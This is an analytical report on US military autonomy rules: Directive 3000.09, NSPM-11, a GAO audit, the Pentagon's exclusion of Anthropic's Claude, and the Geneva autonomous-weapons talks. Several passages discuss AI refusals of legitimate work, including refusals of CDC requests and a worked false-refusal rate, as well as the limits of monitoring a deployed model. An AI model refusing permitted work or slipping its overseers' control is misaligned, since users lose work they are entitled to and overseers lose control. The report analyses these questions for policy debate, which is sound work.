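Hicks and Sherman, who recount both episodes, drew a different lesson from them when they designed Replicator. They left the buying to the services because, in their view, past centrally run reforms had achieved their immediate aims but changed little in the offices that normally buy weapons. A service may also neglect drones once another command is responsible for them. Infantry companies, ships and air bases all need drones, but for different tasks, and a central buyer may know less about each than the services do. But Replicator, which left the services in charge, apparently missed its deadline.

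Reorganising also takes time, and the new command would be the fourth organisation in about two years to be responsible for the work that began as Replicator. Late budgets and a shortage of American factories for motors and batteries probably held Replicator back, and the new command would not by itself fix either problem.

The most immediate doubt about the command is its funding. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) puts the request for autonomous warfare at $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times the current year's $226 million. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up money depends on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority but whose passage is in doubt. Hegseth calls the money a one-time investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's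 *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns that progress on drones and other priorities will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone", and cheap drones that units use up in training and combat need replacing every year. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that if Congress refuses the money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones. The services would then lose some of their own programs to fund the command, which needs their cooperation.

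## The Pentagon's own rules on autonomy and targeting

Any armed drone that the new command buys will have to comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires every weapon it covers to pass tests and leave room for human judgment, and some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but no new text seems to have become public.

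Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which refers to intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 definition drops the word "human", which changes little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The reissue also tied AI in weapons to ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. Breaking Defense quoted an assessment that the new version was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

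### Requirements for every weapon

The directive's best-known clause requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not govern how much thought anyone gives to a particular attack. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. A separate clause on use requires people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

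Another, more concrete clause requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Suppose a combat drone loses its radio link ten seconds after the pilot authorises an attack, and the pilot has allowed two minutes. If the drone needs only 40 seconds, the clause lets it continue. If cloud delays it beyond the two minutes, it must break off because it can't contact the pilot. The clause is only as strict as the limits people set, and the directive doesn't specify a maximum period or area.

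The directive does not cover mines, even though they explode without anyone choosing the target. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to Army Cyber Command's AI agents even if they attacked enemy networks on their own.

The Department of Defense requires both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to undergo hardware and software checks, then realistic tests against an adaptive enemy. Testers must look for behaviour the designers did not intend. If a weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they must show that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature.

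The Pentagon's operational testing office sets the standards for these tests and judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. It also approves the operational test plans of the largest weapon programmes and of others the Pentagon assigns to it. A cheap drone may be in neither group. The service buying it would still have to test it, but the office would not have to approve the test plan.

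The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which, under the glossary's definition, does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The number of tests therefore matters a great deal. A drone that attacks the wrong object one time in 20 has only a 5% chance of getting through 60 test attacks without a mistake (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05), but one that errs one time in 100 has a 55% chance. If a commander launched 1,000 drones with the lower error rate, about ten would attack the wrong object.

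The Department of Defense counts an attack as unintended if it hits people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target. The school strike in Minab may not meet this definition, because planners seem to have meant to hit the building but been wrong about what it was. The directive mainly guards against weapons that malfunction or choose the wrong object, and does much less to prevent strikes based on a wrong entry in a database.

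### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

The Department of Defense normally requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

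In the first review, the officials look at the weapon's design and test plans. They verify, for example, that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. For the second review, they need test results and evidence that trained operators understand the controls. Lawyers must have reviewed the weapon, and somebody must be watching for changes in its data, use or surroundings that could make it fail.

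Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or when they defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations. These defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that select equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than people as targets. A jammer that chooses which enemy radio to disrupt would probably be exempt too, because it uses neither lethal nor physical force.

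Many counter-drone weapons should qualify for the defensive exemptions, and Hegseth has since shortened the other checks on them. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, under a memo he signed on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change creates a new risk, and officials can give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The memo does not change the rules on using these weapons. In it, Hegseth also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay. That is reasonable for a base under attack, but a rushed review could miss the risk that a weapon will mistake a civilian aircraft for a drone.

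The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense sets no time limit on such a waiver. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the weapon must still undergo testing and the ordinary legal review.

The senior review also does not cover early experiments. The first review comes before formal development, which begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design or at an equivalent milestone. The second comes before fielding, which means operational use rather than tests or exercises. A service can therefore try an autonomous prototype in an exercise before either review. Sending the prototype to war would be subject to the second review, because the Department of Defense counts putting a prototype into operational use as fielding.

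The current rules are not well suited to the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The service secretaries, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command have most of the duties to design weapons properly, test them and submit them for review. Other combatant commanders are mostly responsible for how they use weapons. If the new command gets the power to buy its own drones, an updated directive should give it the same duties as Special Operations Command.

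### Four systems on the flowchart

The Department of Defense provides a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. The step before using it is to establish whether the directive treats the system as a weapon.

| System | Who or what selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters software that recommends targets | An officer | No, because the software is not a weapon system |
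| Ground-avoidance software on an armed jet | The software has no targets | No, because it does not select or engage anything |
| Combat drone that fires on a pilot's order | The pilot | No, if the drone has no autonomous mode |
| Drone that picks its own target in a set area | The drone | Yes, before development and before fielding |

The directive does not cover software like the part of Maven that proposes targets. It would cover the same function inside an armed drone, but would not require senior review as long as an operator selected each target.

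Auto GCAS, the software that keeps fighters from crashing into the ground, does not need senior review either. The directive covers autonomy in an F-16's weapons because the jet is an armed platform. But letting software fly the jet for a few seconds does not make its missiles autonomous, even if the pilot is unconscious.

The combat drone passes the first box if it already has approval or will serve only as a semi-autonomous weapon. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft meets the second condition if a pilot always chooses the target. A drone that also has a mode in which it chooses targets itself needs senior review, even if commanders promise to leave that mode off. The Air Force buys the software for these aircraft separately, so a later update could add such a mode to a jet already in service, which would also require a review.

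A drone that picks its own target in a set area qualifies for none of the exemptions from senior review, because it is new, it attacks rather than defends, and it explodes. Supervision by an operator who can stop it is not enough to exempt it. But if the Navy bought the same drone only to destroy incoming drones near a crewed warship, under supervision, it would need no senior review. Commanders would need approval to switch it to attacking later.

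An approved weapon can need a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings, or the enemy's countermeasures, change substantially. The Department of Defense does not give a numerical test for "substantially". A drone facing a new jammer might need a small correction to its navigation software or a new way of recognising targets. Engineers would have a reason to call either one a small change, because a new review would ground the drone.

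### The update that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the order to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to do so and requires a review of the directive every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, though it may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

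The memorandum does not specify which clauses should change. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for the directive to fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster. That policy also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Having a human on the loop could meet this definition.

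The memorandum has a wider scope than the directive. Its requirements apply to all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt, including Maven and other decision-support systems as well as weapons. Their effect will depend on more detailed rules. The White House ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120 days (by 3 October). It also announced a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

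Trump rescinded a memorandum on the same subject that President Biden had signed in October 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The new memorandum does make commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting these rights, but it gives nobody a new right to sue if they fail. EPIC's objection mainly concerns the treatment of citizens and their data, and is less relevant to whether a drone may choose a target in war.

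### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The unpublished targeting doctrine is not classified, and Bloomberg News reviewed a copy. The passage on AI starting actions while people monitor comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Bloomberg News calls this the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing people from life-and-death decisions. That is a little stronger than the quoted text. In the passage on AI starting actions, a person still watches, and an "action" could be either sending a drone to look at a vehicle or firing at it. The passage on complete autonomy is qualified with "may". But Directive 3000.09 already allows both supervised and fully autonomous weapons after review, so the Pentagon could move in this direction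 without repealing any ban.

The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, according to the passage quoted by Bloomberg News, but the doctrine does not supply them. Its warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight is also hard to put into practice. According to Mail.ru, the doctrine says algorithms can analyse intelligence on a scale and at a speed far beyond human ability. An officer therefore can't oversee this work by repeating it. The officer needs independent evidence or a sample small enough to check properly, and the published passages offer no method for either.

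The doctrine's other main addition is guidance on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff approved the doctrine weeks after Hegseth announced the investigation into the Minab strike, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg News that the changes came from a review lasting several years. It is unclear whether the war influenced them. By the time the doctrine was approved, Hegseth had cut most of the specialists best placed to apply the guidance.

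Asked about the doctrine, an unnamed Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive does not require this, though the statement may be one reason people think it does. The statement is not a rule, and it does not define "critical". If the decision to fire at an incoming missile is critical, the supervised defences that the directive exempts from senior review would contradict the statement whenever they fired without waiting for approval.

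### What the auditors found

The best recent evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines is *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office's audit of 14 October 2026. The auditors examined ten of the 378 uses of AI that Pentagon officials had counted by February.

The auditors compared the projects with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy, which rests on two sets of guidelines. The ethical principles of 2020 require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceable means that the people concerned understand how a system was built and how it works, and governable means that they can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memo added six tenets for applying the principles. According to KJZZ, these stress oversight across the Pentagon, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. Alissa Czyz,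 who directed the audit, noted that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

Most of the ten officials who answered the survey had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, KJZZ reports. This may be a good sign, because a team has to look for risks to find them. The other four projects may be safer, or their teams may have looked less hard.

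Some of the projects were at an early stage, so it is less surprising that nobody had settled how to monitor them. The auditors also did not choose the ten projects at random, and they relied on what officials told them. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% across all projects. The survey shows that some military AI projects do not follow the guidelines, but not how common this is.

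The Responsible AI Division, which promotes the tenets within the Pentagon's AI office, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told auditors they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation that had placed the AI office under the research and engineering chief, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). If the three staff had to examine every known use of AI, each would have 126 to review. Their job is mostly guidance and education, but they could not give much help to so many teams.

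A Pentagon working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told auditors that during the gap they had faced problems that closer cooperation could have eased. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete, Military Times reports.

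These delays matter for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with the ethical principles and that plan. Officials reviewing an autonomous weapon may have to judge it by a plan that is nearly half unfinished. Some of the unfinished efforts may have little to do with weapons. But the directive also relies on the AI office to write guidance on testing AI in weapons and to turn the principles into requirements that engineers can test.

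The auditors recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but had done neither by 22 October. The auditors also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two earlier recommendations, on dividing responsibility for AI work and identifying which of its staff work on AI.

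### Too slow or too loose?

Hegseth objects to AI safeguards because they take time. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was talking about military AI in general, but the argument also applies to the directive, because a drone that spends six months in review may face new jammers by the time officials approve it.

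The exemptions and the waiver answer part of this objection, since the senior review does not delay semi-autonomous drones, most defensive weapons or urgent cases. Testing is harder to skip because the armed forces need the results. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be "considered the same as operationally effective AI". He means that the tests that reveal a dangerous weapon also show operators what it can and can't do. He is right about most testing, although a force losing a battle might sensibly accept a drone that works only 70% of the time. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how long the senior reviews take or how many weapons have had one, so it is hard to tell whether they have delayed anything important.

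Other critics say the rules are too weak. "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, adding that the law was not keeping up with the technology. "Appropriate" human judgment can mean very little, and because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, officials can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Gillibrand is behind some of the provisions in a defence bill that would put part of the testing rules into law, but NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve either.

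A flexible standard has a practical advantage. If a rule required the same human action from a ship's crew under missile attack and a planner choosing next week's targets, it would be either impossible for the crew to follow or far too lenient for the planner. The Pentagon could make the standard more precise and keep its flexibility by setting separate minimum standards for missile defence, attacks on vehicles and attacks on buildings.

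The omission of decision-support software is harder to defend. If the Pentagon treated the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, as CSIS wants, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous and would still not need senior review. But it would need a legal review, certified training for its operators, and realistic testing against an enemy who tries to deceive it.

Having to test changes under the directive would slow Maven's updates, though its developers could limit the delay by testing a new map display less thoroughly than a new method of ranking targets. Even then, applying the existing clauses might not have exposed the outdated record in Minab. The directive's explicit requirement to watch for changes in a system's data inputs is part of the senior review, so it would not apply to Maven, a semi-autonomous system, unless the Pentagon extended it.

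## Limits sought by a supplier, Congress and other states

The Pentagon can rewrite its rules on autonomous weapons, but in 2026 outsiders tried to set limits that it could not change alone. Anthropic, whose Claude language model was part of Maven, refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by excluding Claude from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September. Some members of Congress want to put part of the testing rules into law. In November, states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding.

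### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms were looser than the commercial ones, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

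In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

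Accounts differ on what else the terms ruled out. Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic forbade using its software for weapons development and "battlefield management applications", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted. RedState's account is probably right about the military terms, because it is a conservative site with no obvious reason to flatter the company. Michael may have been describing the commercial terms.

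The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a local radio station. This suggests that the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who should set limits on these uses. But "human involvement" is a loose phrase. If a commander chooses an area and a drone picks its own target there, there has been some human involvement, but Anthropic could still have called this lethal autonomous warfare.

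### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that he found Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

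Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then forbade companies that work with the military to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave him this power. The war against Iran, in which US forces still used Anthropic's models, began on 28 February.

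The Pentagon made the formal designations in early March under two laws. On 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

Other suppliers seem to have accepted the Pentagon's wording. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and he told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal hours after the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival at a bad time for his own company, and the California court does not set out OpenAI's terms. If the layer works as its name suggests, OpenAI may have accepted the clause and relied on technical controls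 instead of a contractual ban.

### Who should set the limit?

A model's developer has seen it fail in ways that a buyer may not discover until a war. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Aircraft manufacturers similarly set a maximum load for the wings, and nobody regards this as interference in military strategy. The argument for a developer's limits is particularly strong for autonomous weapons, because nobody reviews each output before it leads to an attack. The word "lawful" also adds little protection if the main restraint on such weapons is the Pentagon's own directive.

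This argument does not support the refusal on surveillance nearly as well. A more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective and so strengthen Anthropic's objection. Here the company was relying on its view of what the law ought to forbid. It may be right, but building a language model gives it no special authority on that question.

One argument for the government's position is that voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not the chief executive of an AI company. If each supplier set its own limits, a headquarters using five companies' software would have to follow five sets of rules, any of which might change with the next contract or owner. Commanders also need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction.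 A cruise missile 30 kilometres away and flying at 250 metres per second would arrive in two minutes, leaving little time to request an exception.

The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But only Anthropic could grant exceptions to that policy, which gave it a decision to make, so Michael's worry had some basis.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the California court said the Pentagon was free to choose one. Both arguments are therefore compatible with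 the two sides ending their relationship, but neither justifies Hegseth's order, which requires even a company that sells boots to the Army to stop using Claude for its accounts.

### What a refusal can enforce on a classified network

Anthropic hands each model over to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and the companies that run the computers test it before use. After that, according to evidence the government did not rebut in California, Anthropic can't see what users ask the model, change it or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

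The restriction in the contract therefore works only if the Pentagon and its contractors comply, or if Anthropic learns that they have not. It could then complain, go to court or decline to supply the next model. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests, so it has few ways to find out how Claude is being used except by asking. This may explain why an Anthropic executive asked another software vendor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The question badly damaged relations. Defence officials saw it as a supplier second-guessing a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use.

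Training a model to refuse certain requests is a stronger method, because the training still applies when the model runs on a classified network. But the model has to recognise a forbidden use from the text it is given. If someone asks Claude to rank ten vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers, the request is the same whether an officer will study the list or a drone will automatically attack the first vehicle on it.

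A model trained to be suspicious will also refuse legitimate work. Imagine that a command sends 100,000 requests a day, ten of them for a forbidden use, and that the model refuses 90% of the forbidden requests and 0.1% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) It makes nine correct refusals and about 100 wrong ones, so the share of refusals that are correct is

9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%.

An analyst who gets a wrong refusal can rephrase the question, but in an automated process that nobody is watching, a wrong refusal might stop everything. The government's example of a real refusal was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude turned down some requests in 2025. This is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the agency was using the commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

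Even if Anthropic succeeded in keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, it couldn't stop the Pentagon from building them. Maven's image-recognition models are separate from Claude, and the Pentagon can buy language models from other companies.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. The rulings conflict on why the Pentagon acted, but they also apply different laws.

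| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 USC 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
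| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended in large part on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates a product when it trains the product to refuse tasks, even with what he called "noble intentions". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority read the 2018 law as applying to what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the motive.

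The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on the company's control over training, the possibility of updates and past refusals. It concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

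This is a serious concern, since a missile-defence crew can't wait for a supplier to correct a wrong refusal, but it applies to other models too. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of that kind. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term set it apart. The majority could answer that the refusal is relevant, because the Pentagon learned from it that this supplier wants to limit what the model does.

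Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and she warned that a contractor must now agree to the defence secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her warning is hard to dismiss, because language models are commonly trained to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading the secretary could probably designate most developers.

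Judge Rita Lin, in California, had found that the Pentagon was retaliating against speech. The best evidence of retaliation is that Michael wrote in his own memo that the risk grew partly because Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had also accepted the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a danger. The appeals court instead treated the exclusion as a response to the contract dispute. The dispute plausibly explains the removal of Claude from military systems, which the Pentagon might have wanted even if Amodei had said nothing in public, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

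Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the litigation (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and the court does not appear to have decided yet.

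For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work, but the California injunction blocks the wider measures. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all its work with Anthropic. Michael said in November that it was not using Claude for "war activities". He probably meant that Maven no longer uses it, though the quoted remarks do not mention Maven.

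### What Congress could change

The clause that Anthropic rejected permits all lawful uses, so Congress can narrow it by making particular uses unlawful. A statute would apply to every supplier and remain in force under the next defence secretary. It would also remove the objection that a private company is setting the limits. Congress could also settle the dispute over the 2018 law by requiring that the manipulation be malicious. The Pentagon could then no longer use that law against a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

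The provisions that Senator Gillibrand supports do not define human judgment, and the wording matters a great deal. The table applies three rules, invented for comparison, to three cases.

| Rule | Officer approves Maven's top suggestion within a minute | Drone picks its own target in a set area | Ship's defences fire at missiles while a person watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must be able to exercise appropriate judgment | Allowed | Allowed if the limits are suitable | Allowed |
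| A person must select each target | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A person must check each target against evidence the software has not used | Forbidden without that check | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first rule is close to the Pentagon's current standard. The second would ban the kind of weapon that worries people most, but it would need an exception for defending ships and bases. The second rule would not have protected the school in Minab, because people appear to have approved that target. The third might have protected it if it had led someone to look at a recent satellite picture. Applying the third rule to every target would slow attacks on moving launchers, so Congress might reasonably limit it to buildings and other fixed sites.

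Congress can also require reports. Reporting requirements are easier to pass than bans, but their usefulness depends on the deadline. Under the House bill on Minab, the Pentagon would control when the 30-day reporting period begins. A requirement to report every waiver of the senior review for autonomous weapons would work better if the deadline ran from the day an official signs the waiver.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

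An act of Congress would not bind Russia or China, so binding them would require an international agreement. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. In 2026 a group of government experts completed a report containing "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The treaty's members then met from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years.

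Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted the conference to order one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, so a large majority cannot order negotiations.

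The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November and ended in a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. They may propose a binding protocol or something weaker. The United States belongs to the treaty and could have blocked the decision but let it pass, which is weak evidence that it would accept a binding text in 2028.

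The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, said the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. The compromise goes further than another round of general discussion, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline. But states that oppose a binding rule have given up very little, since they can still refuse one in two years.

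The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. This would be much stricter than US policy, which allows weapons that select people as targets once senior officials have reviewed the weapons. A ban on unpredictable weapons could also affect aircraft that use learned software to choose targets, depending on how much testing the ban required to show that a weapon is predictable.

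A treaty would also need a way to check compliance. This would be harder than counting missiles, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could switch between the two with a software update. States could require each weapon to record who approved an attack and when, though few armed forces would want to show these records to a rival. A binding rule could still be useful without inspections, because it would give military lawyers a reason to reject a design and allies a reason to refuse to host the weapon.

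Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. A treaty with that definition would cover a drone that finds and attacks a launcher by itself, but it would not cover Maven if an officer approved each target, even if each approval took only a few seconds.
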